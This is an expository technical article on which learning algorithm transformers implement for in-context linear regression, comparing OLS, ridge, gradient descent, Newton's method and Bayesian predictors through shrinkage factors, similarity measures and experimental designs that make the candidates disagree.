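# Telling which learning algorithm a transformer runs, using inputs on which the candidates disagree

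## In-context regression, the reference learners and how agreement is measured

In-context learning is prediction from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. It is best known from large language models. For example, if a user types a few French words with their English translations and then adds another French word, the model supplies the translation. These models are transformers, which pass a sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines the vector at each position with the vectors at earlier positions.

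A network with fixed weights can pick up a new rule from a handful of examples. How it does this is hard to study in language, because nobody can list the rules that might fit a prompt. Since 2022 researchers have studied a much smaller version of the problem, in which they train a transformer from scratch on linear regression and ask which textbook procedure its predictions follow. Researchers have argued for least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent, Newton's method and Bayesian inference. These procedures predict nearly the same numbers on many prompts, so evidence for one is often evidence for several. Whether a result favors one procedure over the others therefore depends a good deal on which prompts the experimenter picks and on the exact claim being tested.

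### The standard experiment

Later work largely follows the setup that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) used in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For each training prompt, they draw a weight vector w, which defines the task. Its d entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. They then draw inputs x₁, x₂, … from the same kind of Gaussian and compute the labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The transformer receives the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … and predicts yᵢ at each xᵢ. Because w never appears in the prompt, the prediction can depend only on xᵢ, the earlier pairs and the network's trained weights. The training loss is the squared error of these predictions, averaged over all positions, including the first, where there are no earlier examples. One forward pass gives the predictions for every prompt length.

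Garg and colleagues used d = 20 and a GPT-2-family network that is small by current standards, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million parameters. Each input is 20 numbers and each label is one, so they padded the labels with zeros to the same length. They trained the network for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 fresh prompts, or 32 million different tasks, starting with simpler tasks to speed up training. Then they froze the weights and tested the network on new tasks. Memory of the training tasks cannot explain its performance on the new ones, because by their calculation the best-fitting of the 32 million training vectors would leave an error more than a hundred times larger than the network's at 40 examples.

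Other groups have changed this setup. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, worked mainly with d = 8 and prompts of 40 pairs. They sometimes added Gaussian noise εᵢ of variance σ² to the labels, so that yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ, and also tried different values of τ², the variance of the distribution from which they drew w. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, kept the architecture and d = 20. In some experiments, they drew the inputs from a Gaussian with much larger variance in some directions than in others, and changed those directions for each prompt. Experimenters can control the noise, the prior over tasks and the shape of the input distribution, all of which matter for telling the candidates apart.

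Linear regression is used mainly because its good solutions are available in closed form. The experimenter can write down the best possible prediction for each prompt and measure how far the transformer's prediction is from it. Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on decision trees and small neural networks, but there they compared the transformer with fitting procedures that are not known to be optimal, so a mismatch is hard to interpret. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a minimal case of linear regression. With one-dimensional inputs, no noise and two examples, the least-squares estimate of the weight is (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)/(x₁² + x₂²). Because the transformer's own weights do not change, it has to represent that estimate, or something that serves the same purpose, in its activations. Linear regression also has many well-understood algorithms, which makes it easy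 to list candidates but hard to tell which one the transformer runs.

### The reference learners

A reference learner is a known procedure whose predictions we compare with the transformer's. Each learner below estimates a weight vector ŵ from the examples and predicts ŵ·x for a query input x. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n example inputs, let y be the vector of labels, and let S = XᵀX, a d × d matrix that measures how far the inputs extend in each direction. All of these learners use the examples only through S and Xᵀy.

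We can use the same small prompt as an example for all of them. Let d = 2, with the examples x₁ = (1, 0), y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (0, 2), y₂ = 4. Then S is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and Xᵀy = (2, 8).

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples:

ŵ = S⁺Xᵀy

Here S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse if S has one and otherwise inverts S only along the directions that the inputs cover. On the small prompt, OLS gives ŵ = (2, 2), which fits both examples exactly. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit exactly, and OLS in this literature means the one with the smallest norm. Without the first example, every vector (c, 2) fits the remaining one, and OLS returns (0, 2). When there is no noise, this minimum-norm vector is the projection of the true w onto the span of the example inputs, which is why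 Garg and colleagues treat it as the ideal answer for short prompts.

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the squared norm of the weights:

ŵ = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. With λ = 1, the small prompt gives ŵ = (2/2, 8/5) = (1, 1.6). As λ goes to zero, ridge approaches minimum-norm OLS, which is therefore also called "ridgeless" least squares, as in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). That paper and some others write the penalty inside the inverse as nλ, so λ values from different papers can't be compared without checking which convention each paper uses.

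Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves the weights a small way in the direction that reduces the squared error:

w ← w + η(Xᵀy − Sw)

Here η is the step size, and the learner is the result after t steps. With η = 0.2, one step on the small prompt gives (0.4, 1.6) and two give (0.72, 1.92). With a small enough η and enough steps, the procedure converges to minimum-norm OLS. The argument in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* is that every step adds a combination of the example inputs, so the weights never leave the span of those inputs, and the only least-squares solution in that span is the one of smallest norm. Starting at zero matters because no step can change a component of the starting vector outside the span. Several different learners go by the name gradient descent. The comparisons of Akyürek and colleagues include one that takes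 a single step on all the examples at once and one that makes a single pass, updating on one example at a time.

Iterative Newton's method builds up an approximation M to the inverse of S and then applies it to Xᵀy:

M ← 2M − MSM, ŵ = MXᵀy

The Newton iteration here computes the inverse S⁻¹. It differs from Newton's method for minimising a squared error, which needs S⁻¹ and, given that, finishes in one step. The iteration is fast because each step squares the error I − SM, as multiplying out I − S(2M − MSM) = (I − SM)² confirms. If SM falls short of the identity by 0.1 in some direction, it falls short by 0.01 after one iteration and by 0.0001 after two.

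Fu and colleagues start from M = αS, which keeps M within the directions the inputs cover, so the limit is again minimum-norm OLS even when S has no inverse. α must be positive and less than 2 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue of S. Their paper gives α as equal to this bound, but that value sends the estimate along the top eigenvector to zero after one iteration, so an implementation needs a slightly smaller α. On the small prompt with α = 0.1, two iterations give about (0.69, 1.74) and six give (1.998, 2.000).

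### The posterior mean, and why it is sometimes ridge

The remaining reference learner comes from asking which prediction has the lowest expected squared error. Let m be the mean of the query's label given everything in the prompt. For any other prediction f computed from the same prompt,

E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − m)²] + E[(m − y)²]

because the cross term vanishes: once the prompt is fixed, y − m averages to zero. The second term on the right does not depend on f, so the best choice is f = m. For a linear task m is the posterior mean of w, its average over all tasks weighted by their probability given the examples, multiplied into the query. This is the Bayes-optimal predictor. Training minimises exactly this expected squared error, so a transformer that minimised it perfectly would output the posterior mean on prompts from its training distribution, whatever went on inside it.

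What the posterior mean looks like depends on the distribution of tasks. Suppose that each entry of w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the label noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The prior density of w is then proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²), and the probability of the labels given w is proportional to exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ²). Bayes' rule says to multiply the two:

posterior ∝ exp( −(1/2σ²) [ ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖² ] )

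The square bracket is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². It is quadratic in w, so the posterior is itself a Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian sits at its peak, which is where the bracket is smallest. Hence

posterior mean of w = (S + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy

and ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² is the Bayes-optimal predictor. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, state this as a formal proposition for their own set-up, which allows inputs with any covariance. If σ² = τ² = 1, the ridge estimate (1, 1.6) on the small prompt is the posterior mean. The fit (2, 2) is perfect on the examples but, given noise of that size and a prior centred on zero, probably too large.

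As σ² goes to zero, λ also goes to zero, and the posterior mean becomes minimum-norm OLS. So on noiseless prompts with Gaussian tasks, a transformer doing least squares and one doing Bayesian inference would make the same predictions, and no amount of data from that distribution can distinguish them.

The equivalence also depends on the prior. For a Gaussian prior with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) completes the square to derive the posterior mean (S/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹)⁻¹(Xᵀy/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹μ₀). The prior pulls this estimate towards μ₀, more strongly in directions where the prior is narrow. If the prior is not Gaussian, the posterior mean no longer has the ridge form. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) works out a noiseless case in which w is equally likely to use all d coordinates or only the first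 half of them. The posterior mean is then an average of two least-squares solutions, one for each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis given the prompt, and no fixed λ reproduces it. If the only possible tasks are the finite set used in training, the Bayes-optimal predictor averages over that set alone and is called dMMSE.

### Same accuracy, same predictions, same procedure

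The sentence "the transformer performs ridge regression" can make at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest form of agreement is that the transformer and the reference learner have equally large errors on average over many prompts. When Garg and colleagues report that their network performs comparably to least squares, equal accuracy is the claim their error curves directly support. Two learners can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual prompts. If the true label is 3, a learner that predicts 2 and a learner that predicts 4 have the same squared error, but their predictions differ by 2.

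Wu and colleagues give a less artificial example, with a proof. They study a simplified transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax. Its prediction is the dot product of the query with ΓXᵀy/n, where Γ is a matrix that stays fixed after training. Ridge regression instead computes a new inverse from each prompt's S, so the two methods give different predictions. Yet their average errors above the noise floor match up to constant factors when ridge is optimally tuned, the signal is not too strong relative to the noise, and test prompts are about as long as training prompts.

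Accuracy determines a learner's predictions only at the optimum. By the identity in the last section, any learner's expected squared error exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by exactly its mean squared distance from the Bayes-optimal predictions. A transformer with zero excess error therefore agrees with the posterior mean on essentially all prompts from the distribution in question. When the transformer or the reference learner is not optimal, we have to compare the predictions themselves.

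That comparison bears on the second claim, that the two learners map the same prompts to the same predictions. This claim is always relative to a set of prompts, so agreement on noiseless Gaussian prompts is a separate claim from agreement on noisy or lopsided ones.

The third claim is about the intermediate steps. One can compute minimum-norm OLS directly with the pseudo-inverse, by running gradient descent from zero to convergence, or by running iterative Newton to convergence. All three give the same final prediction, so the prediction alone cannot show which one produced it. For ridge, Akyürek and colleagues describe a procedure that takes in one example at a time and updates the inverse after each with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which avoids recomputing the inverse from scratch. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that inverting a matrix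 requires division, whereas gradient descent gets the effect of division through repeated multiplication and addition. In the small prompt, for example, the weight on the second coordinate should be 8/4, and gradient descent approaches it through 1.6, 1.92, 1.984 and so on, without ever dividing 8 by 4.

Cognitive science has older names for the last two claims. David Marr distinguished the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, from the algorithmic level, which concerns the representations and processes the system uses to solve it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) summarizes the distinction. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems that compute the same input–output function "weakly equivalent", and for strong equivalence he also required the same algorithm and functional architecture, as *Process-Constituted Intelligence*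 (2026) explains.

Akyürek and colleagues explicitly place their comparisons of predictions at Marr's computational level, and use the hidden states as evidence about the algorithmic level. But they describe the computational-level question as identifying the "kind of algorithms" that the transformer implements. Much of this literature uses "algorithm" to mean a map from prompts to predictions, which is the second claim, but a reader can easily take it for the third.

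### How agreement is measured

Akyürek and colleagues measure agreement in predictions by the squared prediction difference. For two learners A and B it is the average, over random prompts D and random queries x, of the squared gap between their predictions:

SPD(A, B) = E[(A(D, x) − B(D, x))²]

On the small prompt, OLS predicts 2 + 2 = 4 at the query (1, 1) and ridge with λ = 1 predicts 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, so the squared gap is 1.96. The gap at any query x is the dot product of x with the difference between the two weight vectors, (1, 0.4). If the query's coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared gap averages 1² + 0.4² = 1.16 over queries. Papers often divide this by the dimension, which gives 0.58. That is a very large disagreement, because on the same scale a predictor that always outputs zero has an expected squared error of 1 when w and x are both standard Gaussian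 and there is no noise. The full measure also averages over prompts.

Averaging over queries matters because two learners with different weights can make nearly the same prediction at a single query. At the query (1, 1), two steps of gradient descent predict 0.72 + 1.92 = 2.64 and ridge predicts 2.6, so the squared gap is only 0.0016. Averaged over queries, the squared gap between the same two learners is 0.28² + 0.32² ≈ 0.18, more than a hundred times larger. The gap is so small at (1, 1) because the differences between their weights have opposite signs and nearly cancel when added.

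One can also compare the learners' regression weights ŵ. A transformer doesn't provide ŵ directly, so one keeps a set of examples fixed, runs the transformer on many different queries after them, and fits a linear function to its answers by least squares. The fitted coefficients are called the induced weights. Akyürek and colleagues measure the squared distance between two learners' induced weights, averaged over prompts. Fu and colleagues mostly use the cosine of the angle between them, arguing that the distances tend to be small and that the useful information is in the directions.

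For learners that are linear in the query, the distance equals the squared prediction difference when the inputs have identity covariance, as in the example above, where both were 1.16. The two measures differ when the inputs have some other covariance Σ. If δ is the difference between the two weight vectors, the squared prediction difference becomes δᵀΣδ, which gives little weight to directions in which the inputs vary little, whereas the distance δᵀδ weights all directions equally. The measures can also differ if the transformer's answers are not a linear function of the query, because the induced weights then describe only the nearest linear function.

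Fu and colleagues add a measure that compares two learners' errors. For each prompt, they list each learner's error at every position, which is its prediction from the earlier examples minus the true label. They then take the cosine of the angle between the two lists and average it over prompts. A value of 1 means that the two learners' errors follow the same pattern across positions, even if one learner's errors are uniformly larger.

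The last tool compares intermediate steps. Gradient descent and iterative Newton produce an estimate after every iteration. A transformer can produce one after every layer if a new linear readout is trained for each layer while the rest of the network stays frozen. For each layer, Fu and colleagues find the number of iterations at which a reference learner most resembles it, measured by the cosine similarity of errors or of induced weights. They call this the best-matching number of steps and look at how it changes across layers. If it rises by a constant amount per layer, the transformer and the reference learner approach the answer at the same rate.

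The small prompt can illustrate a mismatch in rates if we use iterative Newton in place of the transformer. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.2 as before, we match each Newton iteration to the number of gradient-descent steps that gives the nearest weights. Newton iterations 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 match 2, 4, 8, 15 and 30 steps of gradient descent. The number of steps roughly doubles with each iteration because a Newton iteration squares the remaining error, while a gradient-descent step multiplies it by a constant.

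## Which inputs make the reference learners disagree

On the small prompt, ridge with λ = 1 turned the OLS estimate (2, 2) into (1, 1.6), so it kept half of the first weight and four fifths of the second. Gradient descent and iterative Newton also kept a fraction of each OLS weight, and the fractions rose towards 1 with more steps. The same pattern holds on every prompt if we measure the weights along the right directions. Each learner has its own formula for the fraction it keeps in a direction, which depends only on how far the example inputs extend in that direction. We can use these formulas to calculate in advance which prompts will make two learners disagree.

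### The shrinkage factor

Because S = XᵀX is symmetric, it has d perpendicular eigenvectors. Let v be one of them, with length 1 and eigenvalue s, so that Sv = sv. The eigenvalue equals the sum of (xᵢ·v)² over the examples, so it is larger the farther the inputs extend along v. Suppose s is positive, and let a be the component of the OLS estimate along v. OLS satisfies Sŵ = Xᵀy, so the component of Xᵀy along v is sa. Multiplying by S scales the component along each eigenvector separately, so we can follow each learner along v alone.

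Ridge divides sa by s + λ, which gives a times s/(s + λ). A gradient-descent step changes the current component c to c + η(sa − sc), which multiplies the gap a − c by 1 − ηs. The gap starts at a, so after t steps c equals a times 1 − (1 − ηs)^t. In iterative Newton, m is the component of M along v, and each iteration replaces m with 2m − sm², which squares 1 − sm. If M starts at αS, then 1 − sm starts at 1 − αs² and equals (1 − αs²)^(2^k) after k iterations.

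| Learner | Shrinkage factor along a direction with eigenvalue s |
|---|---|
| OLS | 1 |
| Ridge | s/(s + λ) |
| Gradient descent, t steps | 1 − (1 − ηs)^t |
| Iterative Newton from αS, k iterations | 1 − (1 − αs²)^(2^k) |
| Iterative Newton from αI, k iterations | 1 − (1 − αs)^(2^k) |

If all the eigenvalues of S are equal, every learner multiplies the OLS estimate by a single number. Two learners can then differ only in scale, and suitable settings can remove that difference. For example, if every eigenvalue is 10, ridge with λ = 1 and one gradient step with η = 1/11 both multiply the OLS estimate by 10/11, so they make the same prediction on every query. When the eigenvalues are unequal, one prompt shows the factor at several values of s, and a learner has to match all of them with one setting.

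Standard Gaussian inputs give nearly equal eigenvalues only when the prompt has many more than d examples. For large n and d, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the eigenvalues of S/n between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With d = 20 and 40 examples, this range is about 0.09 to 2.9, a ratio of 34. With 2,000 examples, the ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio is largest when n is close to d. Varying the prompt length also helps, because S grows with n and a claim that the transformer uses a particular λ has to hold at every length.

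### An example with two directions

In this example, S has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 along the two coordinate axes, as it does for a prompt with inputs x₁ = (√10, 0) and x₂ = (0, √0.1). The true weights are (1, 1) and the labels have no noise. The numbers below are calculated from the formulas in the table, not taken from an experiment.

| Learner | Weight on axis 1 (s = 10) | Weight on axis 2 (s = 0.1) |
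|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Gradient descent, 10 steps, η = 0.1 | 1 | 0.096 |
| Iterative Newton from 0.1·I, 10 iterations | 1 | 0.99997 |

The two columns are also the predictions at the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1). The query (1, 0) separates ridge from the other three learners by 0.09. The query (0, 1) separates OLS and Newton from ridge and gradient descent by about 0.9, but barely separates ridge from gradient descent. Among queries of a given length, the one that best separates two learners points along the difference between their weight vectors. The two learners make the same prediction on any query perpendicular to that difference.

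On this prompt, the weights from OLS and ten Newton iterations differ by only 0.00003, so no query of ordinary size can separate them. A prompt whose smaller eigenvalue was 0.001 could, because ten iterations would recover only 0.097 of the second weight, while OLS would still recover all of it. For any fixed number of iterations, a small enough positive eigenvalue will show that the procedure stopped early.

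Newton's result also depends heavily on its starting point. Fu and colleagues start from αS, and with α = 0.01 ten iterations on this prompt give (1, 0.097), almost the same as ten steps of gradient descent. The reason is the s² in the factor, which makes the thin direction start at 0.0001 of its final value, compared with 0.01 for a start at 0.1·I. To bring the second weight within 1% of its target takes 16 iterations from 0.01·S, 9 from 0.1·I, and 459 steps of gradient descent with η = 0.1. (From a multiple of the identity, k Newton iterations have exactly the factor of 2^k gradient steps with η = α.)

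Ridge and gradient descent nearly agree on the second axis (0.091 and 0.096) because their settings happen to correspond. For small s, the ridge factor is about s/λ and the gradient-descent factor is about ηts, so the two agree when λ = 1/(ηt), and here both sides equal 1. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, study this correspondence for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The gradient-flow factor is 1 − exp(−Ts), where T is the sum of the step sizes. They point out that no choice of λ for each T makes the ridge and gradient-flow curves equal, but that λ = 1/T makes them similar.

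The similarity also provably carries over to accuracy. With λ = 1/T, the expected squared error of gradient flow's weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge, whatever the inputs and the true weights. When each method is tuned to its best setting and the errors are averaged over true weights from a prior with no preferred direction, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. We would have to measure a transformer's error curve very precisely to distinguish ridge from early-stopped gradient descent, so we need to look at particular directions.

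Ridge and gradient flow differ most along directions with moderate eigenvalues. At λ = 1/T, their shrinkage factors differ by 1/(1 + u) − exp(−u), where u = s/λ. This difference is largest at u ≈ 2.5, where ridge keeps 0.72 of the OLS weight and gradient flow keeps 0.92. Eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1 lie on either side of this region, so a condition number of 100 makes it very easy to tell ten gradient steps from OLS, but not from ridge.

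### Noise and nearly collinear inputs

Label noise changes the OLS estimate but not the shrinkage factors that multiply it, since their formulas don't contain y. Along a direction with eigenvalue s, the OLS estimate equals the true weight plus an error of variance σ²/s. With σ² = τ² = 1, the average squared OLS weight is 1.1 where s = 10 and 11 where s = 0.1. The average squared gap between OLS and ridge at the query (0, 1) therefore rises from 0.83 without noise to 9.1 with it. Noise magnifies existing disagreements in thin directions, but two learners with the same factor there still agree.

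Noise in training also changes which answer is best. The optimal λ is σ²/τ², so training on noisy prompts favors shrinking the estimates. One can then train the transformer at one noise level and test it at another. Ridge with a fixed λ shrinks by the same factor at both levels, whereas a predictor that infers the noise level from the prompt shrinks more when the examples fit a line badly.

Inputs are collinear when some coordinates are a linear function of the others. Suppose that two coordinates are nearly equal in every example, so that the inputs extend far along (1, 1) and very little along (1, −1). We keep the eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 for these two directions, respectively, and let the true weights be (2, 0), which is (1, 1) + (1, −1). OLS recovers (2, 0). Ridge returns 0.909·(1, 1) + 0.091·(1, −1), or about (1.00, 0.82), and ten gradient steps return about (1.10, 0.90), so both methods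 split the weight almost evenly between the two coordinates even though only the first matters.

The learners barely disagree on a query whose coordinates are equal, like those in the examples. At (1, 1), OLS and gradient descent predict 2 and ridge predicts 1.82. At (1, −1), OLS predicts 2, but ridge predicts 0.18 and gradient descent 0.19. The query therefore has to break the correlation between the coordinates in the examples. That correlation also has to be imperfect. If the two coordinates were exactly equal in every example, S would have eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1), the minimum-norm OLS estimate would be (1, 1), and all the learners would predict 0 at (1, −1).

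### Fewer examples than dimensions

The same thing happens whenever there are fewer examples than dimensions. As we saw, OLS, gradient descent from zero and Newton started from αS give no weight to a direction that no example covers. Ridge gives it none either, because the component of Xᵀy along it is zero. Newton started from αI keeps doubling M along that direction, but M multiplies the same zero component. All of these learners therefore predict 0 for a query along that direction. A single example separates them least, because S then has only one nonzero eigenvalue and the learners can differ only in scale.

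Akyürek and colleagues found that with fewer than d examples, the transformer's predictions consistently match minimum-norm OLS. This is good evidence that the transformer sets the unseen part of w to zero, but it does not favor OLS over ridge or gradient descent from zero, which also set that part to zero. Separating the three requires comparing how much of w each learner keeps in the directions that the examples cover.

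A Bayes-optimal predictor for tasks with correlated weights can disagree with OLS, ridge and gradient descent from zero. Suppose the two entries of w each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and the prompt contains one noiseless example, x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 1. The first weight must be 1, so the posterior mean of the second is 0.8. At the query (0, 1), the other three learners output 0, whereas the Bayes-optimal predictor outputs 0.8. If we change y₁ to 2, its output doubles to 1.6. That rules out a simpler explanation, gradient descent from a nonzero starting vector, whose output at (0, 1) does not depend on y₁. These predictions come from the Gaussian posterior formula. To test them, one would train a transformer on tasks with correlated weights and give it prompts with one example.

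### Rescaled labels

OLS, ridge, gradient descent from zero and iterative Newton all multiply Xᵀy by a matrix that depends only on the inputs, so multiplying every label in a prompt by c also multiplies their predictions by c. A transformer that clearly broke this rule would differ from all four, whatever their settings. The rule and the counterexamples below follow from the formulas.

A predictor with a discrete prior is not linear in the labels. Suppose d = 1, w is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt contains one example, with x = 1 and label y. Bayes' rule gives odds of exp(2y) in favor of w = 1, so the posterior mean of w is tanh(y). This estimate is 0.46 for a label of 0.5, 0.76 for a label of 1, and 0.9999 for a label of 5. A linear rule that gave 0.46 for the first label would give 0.92 and 4.6 for the other two. The posterior mean cannot exceed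 1, however large the label is, because it is a weighted average of 1 and −1. The dMMSE predictor is limited in the same way, because it averages over a finite set of tasks.

When the noise variance is unknown, a larger label can even lower the estimate of w. Suppose w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.1 or 10 with equal probability. With one example at x = 1, a label of 1 makes low noise more likely, and the posterior mean of w is 0.65. A label of 5 is very unlikely under low noise, so almost all the posterior probability goes to high noise, and the posterior mean is only 0.46.

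Large labels may fall outside the range the transformer saw in training, where it could fail for reasons unrelated to any prior. Without noise, scaling the labels by c is the same as scaling w by c. In the standard setup with d = 20, the norm of w varies by about 16% from task to task, so a factor of 1.3 still gives fairly ordinary prompts, but a factor of 5 does not.

We can test linearity without leaving the training distribution. If independent tasks w and w′ give label vectors y and y′ on the same inputs, the labels (y + y′)/√2 belong to the task (w + w′)/√2, which has the same Gaussian distribution as w. Any Gaussian label noise also keeps its variance. A rule that is linear in the labels must predict (p + p′)/√2 on the combined prompt, where p and p′ are its predictions on the original two. This test is stricter than rescaling the labels. Conjugate gradient, another iterative method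 that Fu and colleagues compare with the transformer, chooses its search directions partly from the labels. Its predictions scale with the labels, but if it stops early they generally fail this test.

None of these label tests can separate OLS from ridge or gradient descent. For that, the eigenvalues have to do the work.

### Blind spots of the similarity measures

A well-chosen prompt helps little if the measure of agreement ignores the difference it produces. Multiplying either of two induced weight vectors by a positive number doesn't change the cosine between them, so cosine ignores uniform shrinkage. On a prompt with equal eigenvalues, a learner that keeps 1% of the OLS estimate has a cosine of 1 with OLS. In the example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, the cosine between ridge and gradient descent is 0.99999, even though ridge's prediction at (1, 0) is 9% lower. Fu and colleagues report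 in a footnote that Euclidean distance led them to the same conclusion as cosine, which supports their comparison of convergence rates. But the amount of shrinkage is the main evidence for telling ridge from OLS, so that comparison also needs a distance or a ratio of norms.

The similarity of errors has a different weakness. Both learners' errors include the same label noise from the query. Suppose their predictions miss the noiseless label w·x by unrelated amounts, each with a mean square of 0.1σ². The cosine between their errors is then about σ²/(1.1σ²), or 0.91. If the mean square is 0.01σ², the cosine is 0.99. As both learners become more accurate, the shared noise makes up more of each error, and the measure reflects less of how they differ.

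Removing the noise doesn't fully solve the problem, because on short prompts the learners share an error from the part of w that the examples don't yet determine. Even a predictor that ignores the prompt and always outputs zero can therefore look similar to OLS. With d = 20, standard Gaussian inputs and 5 noiseless examples, OLS misses on average three quarters of the squared length of w, while the zero predictor misses all of it, so the cosine between their errors is about √0.75, or 0.87. Over a whole sequence of 40 examples the cosine is still about 0.49, even though the errors of OLS vanish from the twentieth example on and only the earlier positions add to the cosine. Similarity scores should therefore come with the score of a trivial predictor for comparison.

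The squared prediction difference reflects shrinkage and isn't inflated by errors the learners share, but it gives little weight to directions in which the queries vary little. In the two-direction example, the average squared difference between the predictions of OLS and ten gradient steps is 0.82 if the query's coordinates each have variance 1. It falls to 0.008 if the queries vary as the examples do, with variances of 1 and 0.01.

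A more direct approach is to measure the shrinkage curve. This involves fitting the transformer's induced weights, taking their component along each eigenvector of S, and dividing it by the OLS component. If the resulting factor at eigenvalue s is g, ridge would need a penalty of s(1/g − 1) to produce it. This implied penalty is λ in every direction for true ridge regression, but for ten gradient steps with η = 0.1 it falls from about 0.95 at s = 0.1 to 0.84 at s = 0.3 and 0.09 at s = 3.

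A claim that a transformer runs ridge regression has to specify how the penalty may vary. Ali and colleagues prove that every iterate of gradient descent from zero, with a small enough step size, is the exact solution of a least-squares problem with a quadratic penalty whose strength varies with direction. If ridge may have a different penalty in each direction and on each prompt, no input can distinguish it from gradient descent. Requiring the same λ in every direction and on every prompt makes the claim testable.

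### Choosing prompts systematically

Long before transformers, statisticians faced a similar problem when they had to choose where to take measurements to tell two regression models apart. In 1975 Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a criterion called T-optimality, which *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (Dette, Melas and Shpilev, 2012) describes. Statisticians fix the first model and its parameters, then adjust the rival model's parameters to fit the first model as closely as possible at a given set of measurement points. The T-optimal design is the set of points, with a share of the measurements for each, that makes the remaining squared gap between the models as large as possible.

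Adjusting the rival matters a great deal. Suppose the first model is the cubic y = x³ between −1 and 1, and the rival can be any straight line. If we compared the cubic only with the line y = 0, the best points to measure would be −1 and 1, where the cubic is farthest from zero. But the line y = x meets the cubic at both points, so measurements there could never rule out a straight line.

Dette and colleagues compare two designs for this kind of problem, each with 48 measurements. The T-optimal design puts 8 at each of −1 and 1 and 16 at each of −1/2 and 1/2, while the usual design puts 12 at each of four equally spaced points. In their simulations with standard normal errors and a cubic coefficient of 2, a test for departure from a straight line detected the cubic term 90% of the time with the T-optimal design and 64% with equal spacing. The T-optimal design does better because its points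 make the cubic harder to fit with a line. A short calculation gives a mean squared gap between x³ and its best-fitting line of 0.0625 under the T-optimal design and 0.040 under equal spacing.

For in-context regression, a measurement point is a whole prompt with its query, and the rival's parameters are settings such as λ. We can apply the criterion to gradient descent with ten steps of size 0.1, using ridge regression as the rival and noiseless data with true weights of (1, 1). The table shows the distance between the two learners' weight vectors, calculated from the shrinkage factors, for three choices of eigenvalues.

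| Eigenvalues of S | Distance to ridge with λ = 1 | Best-fitting λ | Distance to best-fitting ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 and 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 3 and 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

Ridge with λ = 0.16 exactly reproduces gradient descent on the prompt with equal eigenvalues, even though this is the prompt that puts gradient descent farthest from ridge with λ = 1. If λ can be tuned freely, the prompt that best separates the two learners, among those with two eigenvalues no larger than 10, has eigenvalues close to 3 and 0.3. Its condition number is only 10, but it separates them about twice as well as the prompt with a condition number of 100.

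The size of the gap between reference learners matters because a transformer does not match any of them perfectly. Akyürek and colleagues report squared prediction differences from OLS below 0.01 per dimension at almost every prompt length. On the same scale, gradient descent and the best-fitting ridge differ by 0.0026 on the prompt with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and by 0.012 on the prompt with eigenvalues 3 and 0.3. A transformer with an approximation error near 0.01 could easily be closer to the wrong learner on the first prompt.

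*Robust Discrimination Designs* notes that T-optimality requires the experimenter to fix one of the models in advance, and describes two alternatives. Fedorov's maximin procedure adjusts the parameters of both models to bring them as close together as possible before it chooses the points. For ridge and gradient descent, this works only if λ and the number of steps are limited, because a huge λ and zero steps both give zero weights, and the two learners then agree on every prompt. William Hunter and Albey Reiner's sequential method from 1965 instead fits both models to the observations so far after each round, and takes the next observation where the fitted models differ most. With a transformer, this would mean fitting λ and the number of gradient steps to its predictions, finding a prompt on which the two fitted learners disagree, running the transformer on it, and repeating.

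Vision researchers have used a related idea to compare neural networks as models of human perception. Accurate image classifiers mostly agree on images like those in their training data, even if they rely on different features, so Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, generate images on which two classifiers disagree. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until one network detects a 7 but no 3 with high confidence, and the other detects a 3 but no 7. A person cannot agree with both networks, so the person's judgment is evidence against at least one of them.

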